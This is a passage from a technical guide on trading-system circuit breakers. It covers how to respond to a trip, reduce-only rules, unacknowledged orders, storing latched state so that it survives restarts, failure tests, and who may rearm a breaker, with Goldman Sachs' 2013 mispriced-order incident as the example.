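If the breaker only blocks new orders, someone has two minutes to cancel the quotes. If nobody does, the firm buys another 300 contracts and loses $27,000 on them as the price falls another $1.80, in addition to the $25,000 it loses on its original exposure. If the breaker also cancels the quotes, the firm loses only the $25,000.

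A breaker that allows risk-reducing orders would let the firm finish the hedge. If the firm sells the other 12,500 shares evenly over the first minute, it gets an average of 5 cents less per share than the price at the trip and loses $625.

| Response | Share price falls $2 | Share price rises $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | Loses $52,000 | Loses $2,000 |
| Cancel and block | Loses $25,000 | Gains $25,000 |
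| Allow the hedge to finish | Loses $625 | Gains $625 |

These figures leave out trading costs and small changes in how strongly the options respond to the share price. With a simple block, the firm loses money in both cases because other traders accept whichever quote is out of date. Cancelling the quotes prevents that but leaves the firm with an unintended bet on the share price.

Finishing the hedge is the safest response here only if whatever sends the remaining orders is working properly. If the hedging program caused the trip, a person or another program has to finish the hedge. The problem wouldn't arise if the exchange's options breaker were the only one that had tripped, because the firm could still sell shares on another exchange.

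### Allowing only orders that reduce risk

A reduce-only rule, which allows only reducing orders, has to define what the orders must reduce. In the example, the firm is already short 12,500 shares, and the rest of the hedge would double that short position. A rule that measured each security separately would reject the rest of the hedge but accept an order to buy back the 12,500 shares, which would double the firm's total exposure. The breaker needs to measure the combined exposure of the options and shares.

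India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) has a mode close to reduce-only, called *Risk Reduction Mode*. When a member has committed 90% of its capital or trading limit as collateral, the exchange cancels all of the member's unexecuted orders. It then accepts orders that reduce positions, and checks whether the member has enough collateral for any that increase them. New orders must trade immediately or lapse, so none can stay open and trade later at an outdated price. The member returns to normal trading when the share committed falls below 85%. This is a level trip with an automatic reset, but a latching breaker could use the same mode until someone rearms it.

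Resting orders can also defeat a reduce-only rule. If a firm owns 500 contracts and has two resting orders to sell 500 each, either order alone would reduce the position, but together they would leave the firm short 500. FIA recommends including resting orders when checking a position limit, and the same check would work for a reduce-only rule. Kraken's *order lifecycle* describes how the cryptocurrency exchange handles the problem when an order trades, by filling a reduce-only order until the position reaches zero and canceling the rest.

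With these checks, a runaway can at worst sell the whole position, perhaps at poor prices, but only if the record of the position is correct. NexusFi's *Automated Trading Emergency Protocols*, a guide from a traders' forum, warns that trading software can miss the confirmation of a sale and keep showing a position that no longer exists. Selling this "ghost" position opens a real short position. The breaker should use the broker's or exchange's record of the position.

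### Closing everything automatically

Closing every position ends the exposure without waiting for a person, but it requires another burst of orders just after something has gone wrong. If the closing program has the same fault as the trading program, it can repeat the runaway trading. For example, a program trying to sell the 500 contracts a firm holds might miss the confirmation and resend the order every second. If every order trades, it will have sold 30,000 contracts after a minute, leaving the firm short 29,500.

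Even a working program may have to sell into a thin market, one with few buyers. Suppose the highest bid for the options in the example is 10 cents a share below their value, and buyers will take only 50 contracts at each price, with each price 5 cents lower than the last. The firm would then sell all 500 contracts for $16,250 less than they are worth. It would lose that much after every false trip, while waiting might cost it nothing.

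If many firms have to sell at once, each sale can push the price down and force others to sell. Cryptocurrency exchanges face this problem with perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that traders often buy mostly with borrowed money. The exchange automatically closes a position before losses use up the trader's collateral. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), the exchange starts to close a position after the price falls 9% and must finish before the fall reaches 10%. That gap has to cover fees and any further drop caused by the exchange's own selling.

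If the exchange can't sell in time, it may use autodeleveraging, which forcibly closes profitable positions on the other side of the market to cover the shortfall. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that major exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, did this on 10 and 11 October 2025, during one of the largest waves of forced closures in cryptocurrency derivatives. A trader whose profitable position was one half of a hedge could be left with only the losing half.

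A close-out order can also fail completely. NexusFi describes a trader whose program reached its daily loss limit in December 2022 while holding 14 stock-index futures. The program sent an order to sell at any available price, but CME was rejecting such orders during a US interest-rate announcement. The program received no confirmation and shut down with the position still open. A stop order already resting at the exchange then closed the position. A breaker that cancelled every resting order first would have removed that protection.

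NexusFi recommends repeatedly checking the position until it reaches zero and alerting someone if it doesn't. These checks catch a rejected order, but a program that also resends the order after each check could start trading out of control again.

The usual answer to these objections is to give the job to a separate, simpler program with its own connection and login. It should have no trading strategy, only instructions to cancel orders and reduce positions. In the 500-contract example, its sell orders could be limited to a total of 500 contracts. If an order fails, the program should restore that quantity to the limit only after the exchange confirms that the order can no longer fill. Then even a program that misses every confirmation can't sell more than 500. If it reaches the limit and the position is still open, it should latch and call someone.

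Some exchanges already provide parts of a separate path for cancelling orders and reducing positions. NSE has a separate close-out facility for members whose trading it has disabled. The facility accepts only orders that reduce a client's existing positions. A Federal Register notice describes purge ports, dedicated connections through which a firm can cancel orders it sent through several other connections. FIA recommends that exchanges let firms view and cancel orders independently of their trading systems.

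The separate program also needs a price limit, which may prevent it from finishing. With a limit of 20 cents below the options' value, it will sell only 150 of the 500 contracts in the thin market above. A person then has to decide whether to sell the rest at worse prices.

For the market maker, finishing the hedge costs much less than closing every position. Closing positions automatically is easier to justify when a position could lose more than the firm can afford before anyone arrives, and when there are normally enough buyers.

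### Orders in flight

When a breaker trips, the firm may have sent orders that the exchange hasn't acknowledged. These orders may never have arrived, may be resting at the exchange, or may have already traded. The firm can't tell which from its own records, because a lost order and a lost acknowledgement look the same.

In *Network disconnect recovery testing*, a discussion among programmers, Dermot (2017) considered deleting any order not acknowledged within a minute. K. Frank advised against this because the order might still be live, and suggested holding such orders in a separate uncertain state. Dermot then planned to mark them as withdrawn 120 seconds after reconnecting. This keeps a record of the orders but doesn't cancel them at the exchange. Frank also advised against discarding cancellations that the firm had queued during the outage.

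An order can also keep trading after a firm asks to cancel it. Many trading systems use a standard set of messages called FIX. FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* warns that the "pending cancel" status doesn't mean an order is cancelled. In one example, a firm tries to cancel an order for 10,000 shares after 2,000 have traded, and another 4,000 trade before the cancellation takes effect. In another, all 10,000 trade before the order can be cancelled, and the firm learns that it is too late.

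An exchange may also reject a cancellation because it doesn't recognise the order. If the cancellation travelled on a separate connection, it may have arrived before the order, which could still reach the exchange and trade. The firm should keep treating the order's status as uncertain and check again later.

After stopping new orders and requesting cancellations, the firm can ask the exchange which orders are still active. Northey's *Order Mass Status Request Semantics* describes a FIX message that requests a report on every active order and is intended for recovery after a failure. Orders that have traded in full are no longer active, so the firm also needs the exchange's record of trades. A drop copy can supply this and may also include cancellations and rejections. Article 17 of the UK version of RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own logs with exchanges' records of their outstanding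 orders and exposures, and to do so in real time if the exchange provides the information in real time.

The firm needs to know the results of its orders before it can finish a hedge safely. Suppose an unacknowledged order to sell 5,000 shares in the earlier example had traded. The firm would then need to sell only 7,500 more. If it sold the full 12,500, it would have sold 5,000 too many and would lose $10,000 on the excess shares if the price then rose by $2.

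## Storing the latch so that a restart does not clear it

A person or an automated process may restart a latched system. If the breaker keeps its tripped state only in the program's memory, any restart clears that state.

In the invented case, the breaker trips at the tenth order and the program then crashes. A supervisor process restarts it two seconds later. The variable that recorded the trip is back at its starting value, "not tripped", and the program still misses every confirmation, so it sends ten more orders. Nobody has decided to rearm the breaker, and perhaps nobody knows that it tripped.

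Programs also restart for reasons other than crashes. Installing a new version restarts a program, and cloud platforms sometimes restart one to move it to another machine. Engineers also restart programs that have stopped responding, and they can mistake a latched program for one of these, in which case the trip leads to the restart that clears it.

The breaker therefore has to store its state outside the program, and the program must not act until it finds a record that allows it to act.

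### The steps on a trip, a start and a rearm

```
ON A TRIP
  block new actions in memory
  save the next record number in a second store
  write a record: number, TRIPPED, time, cause, counts,
      software version, scope
  wait up to 2 seconds for both stores to confirm
  alert someone, and say whether they confirmed
  if they did not, keep blocking and try again

ON START
  block new actions in memory
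  read the newest record for each scope that covers this program
  if every record is readable, complete, marked ARMED,
      and no older than the number in the second store
          allow actions
  otherwise
          keep blocking and alert someone

ON A REARM COMMAND (trip number, person, reason)
  if the newest record is not the trip with that number
          refuse the command
  save the next record number in the second store
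  write a record: number, ARMED, trip cleared, person, reason, time
      (the store rejects it if a newer record exists)
  when both stores confirm, allow actions
```

The breaker blocks before it saves the record because saving takes time. At Knight's rate, a runaway system would make about 15 executions during a ten-millisecond write.

The scope is the part of the firm that the breaker covers, such as one strategy, one account or the whole firm. A program may fall under several scopes, and it runs only if all of them are armed. The software version shows whether the code has changed since the trip, but installing a new version must not clear the latch, because an attempted repair can make the fault worse, as Knight's did.

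The two-second limit keeps the alert from waiting on a broken disk. Programs usually confirm a write with fsync, which asks the operating system to put the data on the disk and report back. *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail (and what happens when it does)* (2024) explains that on the OpenZFS file system, fsync may wait forever after a hardware failure. In rare cases it can also report success when the data never reached the disk.

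The start-up rule treats a missing record as a trip, so a new system can't run until someone creates its first armed record. Software for the Ethereum blockchain takes a similar approach. Computers called validators sign Ethereum's blocks and lose money if they sign two that conflict, so their software keeps a database of what they have signed. The *slashing protection* in Lighthouse, one such program, treats a missing database as an error and advises the operator to look for the old one. An operator who is certain the old one is gone must start the program with a special option to create a new one.

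### Why a rearm names the trip it clears

Suppose a breaker trips at 10:00 and writes record 41. A risk manager sends a command to rearm it, but the connection hangs. The manager tries again at 10:05, and the second command works and creates record 42. At 10:06 the breaker trips again, which creates record 43. At 10:07 the first command arrives.

The breaker rejects that command because it names trip 41 and the newest record is 43. If the command contained only "rearm", it would clear a trip nobody had looked at.

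If a second limit trips while the system is stopped, the breaker should write a new record that lists both causes. A command prepared for the first trip will then fail, and the person has to look at the second cause before trying again.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a similar check in a software breaker that resets automatically. According to AWS's *Persistence*, several copies of a program can share one breaker, but only one of them may send the trial request. The store gives a copy permission only if the breaker's opening time matches the time the copy last read, which stops a copy from acting on out-of-date information. But the store keeps that time in whole seconds, so two trips within one second would look the same. Record numbers avoid this problem and don't depend on the computer's clock.

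### A crash between the block and the write

If the program crashes after it has blocked new actions but before the trip is saved in either store, the trip is lost. Both stores still show the breaker as armed, so the program allows new actions when it restarts.

The gap usually lasts only milliseconds, but crashes and trips are not independent. A runaway loop may use up the computer's memory and crash the program at about the moment the breaker trips. Suppose the fault is still there after each restart, and the crash beats the write with probability q each time. The average number of bursts before a trip reaches a store is

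1 / (1 − q)

The average is barely more than one burst if q is 1%, but ten bursts if q is 90%, which is 100 orders in the invented case.

Running the breaker as a separate program on another machine makes q much smaller, because a crash in the trading program then doesn't stop the breaker. The trip would be lost only if the breaker's own machine failed during those milliseconds.

A firm can close the rest of the gap by having the program write "running" when it starts and "stopped" when it shuts down normally. If the stored value is still "running" at the next start, the program must have crashed, and it stays blocked until a person has looked at it. At the earlier figure of $20,000 for a ten-minute wait, a program that crashes once a month would cost the firm $240,000 a year.

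### A full disk

A runaway program can fill a disk with error messages, so the disk may be full when the breaker needs to record the trip. The program stays blocked in memory, and the alert includes a warning that the trip isn't safely stored. If someone then restarts the machine, the program finds armed record 40 on the full disk but the number 41 in the second store. Record 40 is too old, so the program stays blocked. This works only if the second store is on a different disk.

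A firm with only one store can let the breaker delete the armed record when it can't write a new one. Deleting a file usually works on a full disk, and the start-up rule treats the missing record as a trip.

Retrying the same write can appear to work without saving the data. Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020) tested three Linux file systems in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* and found that all three mark data as saved even after fsync has failed. A second fsync may then report success because no data is still marked as unsaved. The breaker should instead write the whole record again, preferably to a new file on another disk.

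backtest-kit's *Persistence Layer* describes a framework that stores trading signals and keeps running when storage fails. If the disk is full, it logs the error and loses the signal, and if a stored file is damaged, it logs the error and ignores the file. A latch stored this way would be lost at the next restart after either error.

### An old backup

Suppose a firm backs up its store on Monday night, when the newest record is 40 and the breaker is armed. The breaker trips on Tuesday and writes record 41. The disk then fails, and an engineer restores Monday's backup. Record 40 is complete and readable, and nothing in it shows that it is out of date.

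A program can detect the missing trip from the number in the second store, but only if the engineer hasn't also restored that store from Monday's backup. After a disaster that destroys a whole site, both stores may be restored from the same night's backups, and then no program can detect the missing trip. The restoration procedure should therefore delete the armed record, so that a person has to rearm the breaker after any restoration.

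*All file systems are not created equal* (2015) covers a study of what crashes do to stored data, and discusses whether applications could avoid many problems by going back to a slightly earlier state. That would be fine for a draft document, which would lose a few minutes of typing, but a breaker that has just tripped would go back to "armed" and the trip would be lost.

### Replicas that disagree

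Firms often run two copies of a system, called replicas, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each replica has its own store, one store may record a trip while the other records an armed breaker. The record numbers help in working out what happened.

| Replica A | Replica B | What happened | What the replicas do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, tripped | 42, armed, clears 41 | A missed the rearm | A copies record 42 and both run |
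| 43, tripped | 42, armed | B missed the trip | B copies record 43 and both stop |
| 43, tripped | 43, armed, clears 42 | A recorded a new trip while B recorded a rearm | Both stop until a person writes record 44 |

Without numbers, the first two cases would look the same, so the replicas would have to stop in both. A replica that had missed a rearm could then keep stopping a healthy system. A single shared store prevents the third case because it accepts only one record with each number.

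If work moves from replica A to another replica when A only seems to have failed, both may end up trading. When an operator moves an Ethereum validator to another machine, Consensys' *slashing protection* requires them to stop the old program, confirm that it has fully exited and won't restart, and only then copy the safety record across. A trading firm can follow the same order, so that the old program can't add a trip to its own record after the new one has started.

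### A network split

A shared store on one machine fails when that machine does. Firms can instead keep three copies on separate machines and count a write as saved once two machines have confirmed it. When a program starts, it must read at least two copies. Any two copies include at least one that has the latest record, so the program can't miss a saved trip.

Suppose a network fault leaves replica A able to reach one copy and replica B able to reach two. If A restarts, it stays blocked because it can't read two copies. If A is already running, it needs another rule, because it won't receive notice of a trip on B's side. The store can give each replica permission to run for five seconds at a time, and A blocks itself when it fails to renew that permission. A can still send orders for up to five seconds after a trip on B's side, although its own breaker still stops it at its own limit.

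The reverse case remains unsolved. If A's breaker trips during the split, A blocks itself but can't notify B, which keeps renewing its permission from the two copies it can reach. B could stop whenever it loses contact with A, but then a failure of either replica would stop both, and the firm would lose the benefit of having two. If both replicas have the same dangerous fault, someone has to see the alert from A's trip and stop B with a kill switch.

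### A counter that restarts at zero

A restart also clears the count of recent actions. For a one-second window, the resulting count of zero is often correct, because a program that takes more than a second to restart has sent nothing in the last second.

But a program that keeps crashing may never reach its limit if each restart resets the count. Suppose the program in the invented case crashes after every nine orders and takes one second to restart. It sends nine orders every 1.45 seconds, or about 22,000 an hour, but never reaches the count of ten that would trip the breaker. This continues until someone notices or the supervisor's own restart limit stops it.

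A count over a longer period catches this fault if the count survives restarts. When the program starts, it can query the exchange for the number of orders the program has sent that day and continue from there. A daily limit of 500 orders would then stop the program after about 80 seconds. If the count reset to zero, each restart would allow another 500. If the exchange doesn't respond, the program should stay blocked or start from the last count it stored.

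### When the store is down

Under this design, a healthy program can't start while its store is down. If it also needs permission every five seconds, it stops soon after the store goes down. If the store were unavailable 0.1% of the time, the program would lose about 1.6 of the roughly 1,640 hours that US shares trade each year. At the earlier cost of $2,000 a minute, that is nearly $200,000 a year.

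Keeping three copies reduces this downtime. If each copy is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, two or more are down together for about 18 seconds of trading a year. Copies that share a power supply or a network will fail together more often.

AWS's breaker does the opposite. If it can't read the store, it logs a warning and lets calls through, on the principle that "A circuit breaker must never become the outage it is meant to prevent." It also lets calls through if it finds no record. This suits a breaker that protects calls to a remote service, because the worst result is usually a few more failed calls, and the breaker would soon have reset itself anyway.

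The choice for a runaway depends on the probability that the unreadable record shows a trip and the fault is still there. The threshold for one more restart, based on the earlier figures, is 15% for the trading program and 99.5% for the online shop. If the trading program is latched for ten hours a year and starts happen at random, the chance that a given start falls during a stop is 0.6%. This is below the 15% threshold, so on these figures the trading program should run.

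However, starts don't happen at random, because people restart programs that have stopped. A full disk or a network fault can also cause a trip and take down the store at the same time. If a third of the starts with an unreadable store follow a trip, and half of those trips come from lasting faults, the chance of a lasting fault is 17% and the trading program should stay blocked. The shop should run in both cases. A program that keeps crashing should also stay blocked, because each restart could release another burst.

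Firms under RTS 6 have less freedom, because the record they can't read may show a trip that only a designated person can clear.

### The halt designed for OISY Trade

DFINITY's *MVP Circuit-Breaker Controls* specifies how to stop OISY Trade, an exchange that runs as a program on a blockchain. Administrators can halt the whole exchange or a single trading pair, such as one token priced in another. Both halts are kill switches because a person triggers them, but they have the same storage problem as a latching breaker.

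OISY Trade writes every change to a permanent log and can rebuild its state by replaying the log from the beginning. Before an upgrade, it also saves a snapshot of its memory, which the new version loads. A halt must survive both a replay and an upgrade, so the design records it as an event in the log and includes it in the snapshot.

The exchange checks whether an action is allowed before recording it, but doesn't check again when it replays the log. If a permission changed while a deposit was in progress, the log would contain the change first and then the deposit. A replay that checked permissions would reject a deposit that had happened, and the customer's balance would be wrong. Other systems that rebuild their state from a log need the same separation, so that a halt controls new actions without altering the record of old ones.

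Unlike the start-up rule, the design treats missing halt information as "no controls active". This makes sense for the first upgrade, because the old version had no halts to record in its snapshots. But the new version also omits the information whenever no halt is active, so if a fault dropped an active halt from a later snapshot, the exchange would start trading. An explicit "armed" entry would remove the ambiguity, but someone would have to add one during the first upgrade to keep the exchange open.

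Halting a pair that is already halted changes nothing, but the exchange still logs the attempt. The command to resume trading doesn't name the halt it clears, and a command to resume the whole exchange also clears every halt on an individual pair. Suppose one administrator halts a pair because its token looks compromised, and another later halts the whole exchange because of a fault in order matching. When the second administrator resumes the exchange, the suspect pair starts trading again. A numbered rearm record would clear only the second halt.

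### The Cosmos circuit module

Cosmos is a set of tools for building blockchains. Cosmos' *x/circuit* describes a module that lets an authorised account disable chosen types of message, such as a type with a security flaw, while the rest of the chain keeps working. A disabled type stays disabled until an authorised account resets it.

The list of disabled types is part of the blockchain's data, which must be the same on every computer on the chain. A computer that restarts gets the list back with the rest of that data, and one that lost an entry would no longer match the others. This largely solves the problem of replicas that disagree, but it requires a blockchain, which is too slow for most trading systems.

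Each entry in the list contains only the message type, with no time, cause or number. The module separately reports which account made each change. A reset fails if the type isn't disabled, which catches some late commands. But if someone has disabled the type again, a late reset meant for the first time will still succeed.

The module checks messages in two places. The first check skips messages nested inside other messages, so one of a disabled type can get through. The second check, just before the chain executes a message, catches it. This is another reason to put a trading firm's breaker at the gateway.

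Cosmos no longer actively maintains the module, which it says was "never widely adopted", and dropped support for it in version 0.54 of its development kit. Developers can still use the module.

### Open-source trading frameworks

Many small firms and individuals build their trading programs on open-source frameworks, which differ widely in how a restart affects a halt.

The trading framework NautilusTrader has a halted state in which it refuses every command except cancellations, according to NautilusTrader's *Risk*. The code published by its developer, Nautech Systems, keeps the trading state in a variable in memory, and a new risk engine always starts in the active state. The code announces each change of state with only a placeholder message, so another program couldn't use that message to store the new state. A firm that wants the halt to survive a restart has to save and restore it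 with its own code.

Freqtrade, a cryptocurrency trading program, starts in a stopped state by default and waits for a command to begin trading, according to its *Configure the bot* documentation. Because every restart needs a command, it needs no stored latch. However, a healthy program also has to wait after every crash or power cut. Users can avoid the wait by changing the starting state to "running", but a restart then clears any stop that a person had ordered. Freqtrade also stores locks on individual trading pairs in a database, but these are stored cool-offs because each lock expires at a set time.

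rustrade, a library for trading programs, can save its halt and restore it. The halt begins when the account's loss for the day reaches a limit, and it continues even if later profits bring the loss back below the limit. The saved copy contains the halt and the day it applies to. At midnight UTC the library clears the halt automatically, so a halt that begins at 23:59 lasts one minute. The program using the library also has to save and load the copy itself, and without one the library starts with no halt.

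Expiry times can clear a latch in other systems too. Ironflow's *Circuit Breakers* describes breakers whose state survives a restart but expires after 24 hours. The expiry is harmless for those breakers because they send a trial request after 60 seconds, but a latch in the same store would disappear after a day. rustybt's *Circuit Breakers* describes an order-rate breaker that resets as old orders leave its one-minute window, so it has no latch to preserve.

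The trading platform can also store the halt. A tutorial from MQL5, a site for users of the MetaTrader platform, shows a program that stores a suspension in the platform's own variables, which survive a platform restart. NinjaTrader's *Immediate Trading Halts* describes a halt that the platform applies to a whole group of accounts until someone resumes trading. Restarting a trading program can't clear this halt because the platform holds it.

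### Tests of a stored latch

These tests should run against a simulated exchange that counts every message it receives, because the program's record of what it blocked may be wrong. In the NautilusTrader code, for instance, a halted engine reports a change to an existing order as rejected but then passes it on. A test that checked only for the rejection would miss this.

The tests should also interrupt each write at every step. *All file systems are not created equal* tested 11 applications this way and found 60 weaknesses. Twelve could lose data that should have been safely stored, and 25 could leave an application unable to open.

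| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Trip the breaker, kill the program and let the supervisor restart it | No new orders arrive, and the program shows the number of the trip |
| Trip the breaker and install a new version | No new orders arrive |
| Move the program to a machine that has no record | The program stays blocked and alerts someone |
| Kill the program at each step between the block and the confirmed write | The program stays blocked if either store has the new number. If neither has it, only a design with a "running" marker stays blocked |
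| Fill the disk, trip the breaker and restart the machine | The alert warns that the write failed, and the program stays blocked after the restart |
| Make the store hang during a trip | Orders stop at once, and the alert goes out within about two seconds |
| Damage or shorten the newest record and restart the program | The program stays blocked |
| Restore a backup from before the trip | The program finds that the record is too old and stays blocked |
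| Rearm the breaker, trip it again and resend the first rearm command | The breaker refuses the command |
| Trip one of two connected replicas | Both stop, and both show the same record |
| Cut one replica off from the store | It stops when its permission runs out, and stays blocked if it restarts |
| Trip the breaker and move the clock past midnight, then forward a week | The breaker is still tripped |
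| Crash the program after every nine orders | The daily count carries over and trips at its limit |
| Rearm the breaker correctly and restart the program | The program runs |

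## Rearming: who may do it, on what evidence and in what steps

A stored latch keeps a system stopped until someone rearms it, so the protection depends on that person's judgment. In 2013, circuit breakers at Goldman Sachs blocked a stream of mistaken orders, and staff repeatedly lifted the blocks.

### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Goldman traded options with its customers through a program that compared their orders with the bank's "axes", indications of trades it might be willing to make. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that an axe was supposed to stay inside the program unless it matched a customer's order.

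On 19 August Goldman switched to a new system without telling Mission Control, the unit that monitored the options-trading group, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). Before the market opened the next morning, a configuration error in the new system turned axes into live orders and priced every one at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 mispriced orders to options exchanges in less than an hour.

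Goldman had breakers that could catch this kind of fault by blocking outgoing options orders when the message rate passed a limit. But staff repeatedly lifted the blocks by hand before the open and during the first two minutes of regular trading. By the open, Goldman had stopped creating the orders and begun cancelling those it had sent, but many were still live. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes.

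Goldman could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their obvious-error rules.

The SEC found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policies on the breakers, and that the staff responsible for the breakers did not fully understand those policies. ThinkAdvisor reports that the Mission Control employee who lifted the blocks had no authorisation from the options traders. According to a Reuters report in The Star, the employee believed they had the authority, and nobody objected. The SEC also criticised Goldman's procedures for changing software and its price checks before the open, which were too wide to catch thousands of the $1 orders. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

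The blocked orders contained strong evidence of a fault. They were for options on many shares and funds, all with ticker symbols beginning with I, J or K, and all had the same price. Anyone who looked at a few dozen of them would probably have seen that something was wrong. But the monitoring unit didn't know about the new system, and the traders who might have recognised the problem had not authorised the restart.

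### Eight steps from a trip to normal service

The steps below would have shown that evidence to someone with the authority to refuse to rearm the breaker. They use the invented case in which a program misses the exchange's confirmation and keeps sending an order for 100 shares until the breaker trips at the tenth order.

1. Confirm that the stop holds. The person on duty checks the exchange's record, which shows no orders after the tenth. An engineer saves the program's logs and a copy of its memory before anyone restarts it, because a restart can destroy evidence.
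2. Reconcile orders and positions. The exchange reports ten trades and the program reports none. The firm has 900 shares it didn't want, and the difference between the two records is the first clue to the cause.
3. Name the cause, or record that it is unknown. The engineer replays the exchange's messages to a copy of the program on a test system. The copy ignores the confirmation and repeats the order, which reproduces the fault.
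4. Fix or isolate the cause. The engineer repairs the program, runs the same replay and checks that it now sends only one order. If the repair would take days, the firm can switch off the faulty function or go back to an earlier version. The breaker stays latched during the work, so a failed repair like Knight's can't send orders.
5. Obtain approval. A risk manager who doesn't report to the trading desk looks at the replay and the reconciled position, and either approves the restart or refuses it.
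6. Rearm one scope at a lower limit. The risk manager rearms only this strategy, with a limit of two orders a second instead of ten. If the fault is still there, the firm buys 200 shares instead of 1,000 before the breaker trips again.
7. Watch the program. Someone compares its orders with the exchange's record and can stop it at once.
8. Restore the normal limit. The risk manager makes this a separate decision and records it, so that a temporary limit doesn't become permanent by accident.

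A firm can automate much of the first three steps. When the breaker trips, a screen could show a sample of the blocked orders, the difference between the firm's records and the exchange's, and every software change in the past week. At Goldman, Mission Control would have learned about the new system from the list of changes.

The figures on the approver's screen have to be current. The SEC found that Goldman, in a failure unrelated to the mistaken orders, calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and left out some business units for several months. Someone relying on such a figure could approve a restart without seeing most of the exposure from the past half hour.

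### How long to watch

The watching period should depend on how often the fault appears. If a fault affects one order in every m at random, the chance that n orders pass without showing it is

(1 − 1/m)^n

Suppose that, according to its logs, a program repeated about one order in 200 before the trip. If the repair did nothing, the program would still have about a 5% chance of placing 600 orders in a row correctly, and a 78% chance of placing 50. A run of 600 correct orders is therefore fairly good evidence that the repair worked, but a run of 50 is weak evidence.

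The formula doesn't work for faults with a specific trigger. Goldman's orders went wrong before the market opened, so an afternoon without errors might not test the same conditions. If a fault appears only at the open, the firm should keep the lower limit until the program has traded through at least one open.

### What counts as a cause

Nuclear power has a strict standard for restarting after an automatic shutdown. After failures of the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) letter to reactor operators *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) called for programmes to ensure that operators fully understood the causes of an unscheduled shutdown before restarting. Later NRC guidelines said that, before a restart, the review team should determine the root cause and the sequence of events, and the operator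 should take near-term action to correct the cause.

The 1983 letter also covers how the safety equipment responded, which a trading firm could easily forget to check. A breaker may stop the system and still be faulty. For example, it may have tripped at the fifteenth order instead of the tenth, or one gateway may have received the stop two seconds late. The firm should repair the fault before it relies on the breaker to limit the damage from a restart.

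People at trading firms often blame a trip on a "busy market", which may be true but needs evidence. If the market caused the trip, the program's orders should match customers' instructions or real price changes, and other programs trading the same shares should have been busy too. Blaming a "system glitch" only restates that something went wrong.

### When nobody can find the cause

Sometimes the cause of a trip is still unknown after hours of work, and a firm that applied the NRC's standard strictly would then stay stopped. That makes sense for a reactor, where an accident could be catastrophic, but a trading firm can often limit the loss from a restart to an amount it can afford.

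In the earlier example, waiting costs $20,000 and the breaker trips at 1,000 executions, so one more restart is worth trying if the chance of a lasting fault is below 15%. If the breaker trips at 50 executions instead, a burst costs only $5,750 and the threshold rises to 78%.

The lower limit makes a restart reasonable when the cause is uncertain, but only if the program can do useful work under it. If the program normally makes 65 executions in a busy second, a limit of 50 per second will cause false trips. In that case, the firm could restart the program with fewer customers or fewer securities. A slow fault could stay under the per-second limit, so the firm also needs a low cumulative limit, such as 200 executions for the rest of the day.

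Undoing recent changes also helps, even if nobody has shown that they caused the trip. Goldman could probably have removed its configuration error without understanding it, by going back to the system it had used two days earlier.

If someone restarts the program before the cause of the trip is known, the rearm record should contain "cause unknown", the largest loss the approver has accepted, the name of the person still investigating and an expiry time, such as the end of the trading day. The program should stop again at that time unless someone renews the approval. Otherwise, a few days of normal running can make the investigation seem unnecessary, although an intermittent fault would look the same.

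### Who approves

Goldman's employee worked in a monitoring unit, so independence from the desk wasn't enough to prevent the mistake. Requiring the options traders to authorise the restart might have helped, since they knew their own orders, but traders also lose business while the system is stopped. It would be better if the desk and the engineers supplied the evidence and someone outside the desk decided. The approver needs enough technical knowledge to question the evidence, and their pay shouldn't depend on the desk's profits.

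The breaker's software should check who has authority, because a written list wouldn't have stopped an employee who believed they were on it. The rearm command should work only with an approver's own login, and it should reject the request if that person also investigated the trip. It should also require explicit approval, because the lack of objections at Goldman didn't mean anyone had agreed.

A second approver catches some of the first one's mistakes but delays the restart. Suppose the fault is still there in 10% of requests to rearm, and an approver misses it 20% of the time. One approver would then approve a bad restart in 2% of requests. If a second approver checks the evidence independently, the figure falls to 0.4%. If the second check takes five minutes and each minute of delay costs $2,000, the check costs $10,000 and is worthwhile only if a bad restart would cost more than $625,000.

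In practice, the second approver may trust the first. If that happens half the time, bad decisions fall only to 1.2%, and a second check is worthwhile only if a bad restart would cost more than $1.25 million. On these figures, one approver is enough for a single strategy whose breaker limits the loss to $115,000. A firm-wide restart can cost far more and may justify two. The two approvers should see the evidence separately, and the second should decide before seeing the first one's decision.

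Approvers also have to be available. If the only approver is asleep or on a plane, staff will be tempted to share a login. The firm needs a named deputy, with the same training, for every hour the system runs.

### Waits, daily limits and second trips

Keeping the rearm command locked until the investigator has attached the reconciliation and the replay results is better than relying on a minimum wait. A wait gives people time to look at the evidence, but someone can spend two minutes just waiting to press the button, and every minute costs money even if the checks are already finished. A short wait is still useful in case someone clicks through the forms.

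Limiting the number of rearms caps the harm. If the breaker lets N actions through before each trip and staff can rearm it k times a day at the same limit, a fast runaway can make at most (k + 1) × N actions that day. With N at 1,000 executions and a loss of $115 per execution, one rearm allows a loss of $230,000 and ten allow about $1.27 million. The count should cover everyone who can rearm the breaker. Otherwise, each new shift could use its own allowance on the same fault.

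US workplace electrical safety rules provide a model for rearming. The text on FindLaw forbids people to switch a circuit back on after a protective device has cut it off until someone has determined that this is safe. It also forbids repeatedly reclosing the circuit by hand. No examination is needed if the design of the circuit and its protection shows that the trip was caused by an overload, such as too many heaters plugged in, rather than a fault.

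In a letter on this rule, the US workplace safety agency (OSHA, 2001) says the exception lets an employee without electrical training reset the breaker once after verifying an overload, as long as this doesn't expose them to live parts above 50 volts. If the breaker trips again, a qualified person must examine and repair the circuit before anyone switches it back on.

A legitimate surge of orders is the closest equivalent of an electrical overload. A firm could therefore let a duty manager rearm the breaker once without a full investigation if a separate system has matched every order to a customer's instruction. A second trip should always lead to a full investigation, even if it looks like another surge.

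**A possible escalation plan**

| Event | Who can rearm | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| First trip of the day, and every order matches a customer's instruction | A duty manager outside the desk | The matched orders and the firm's current position |
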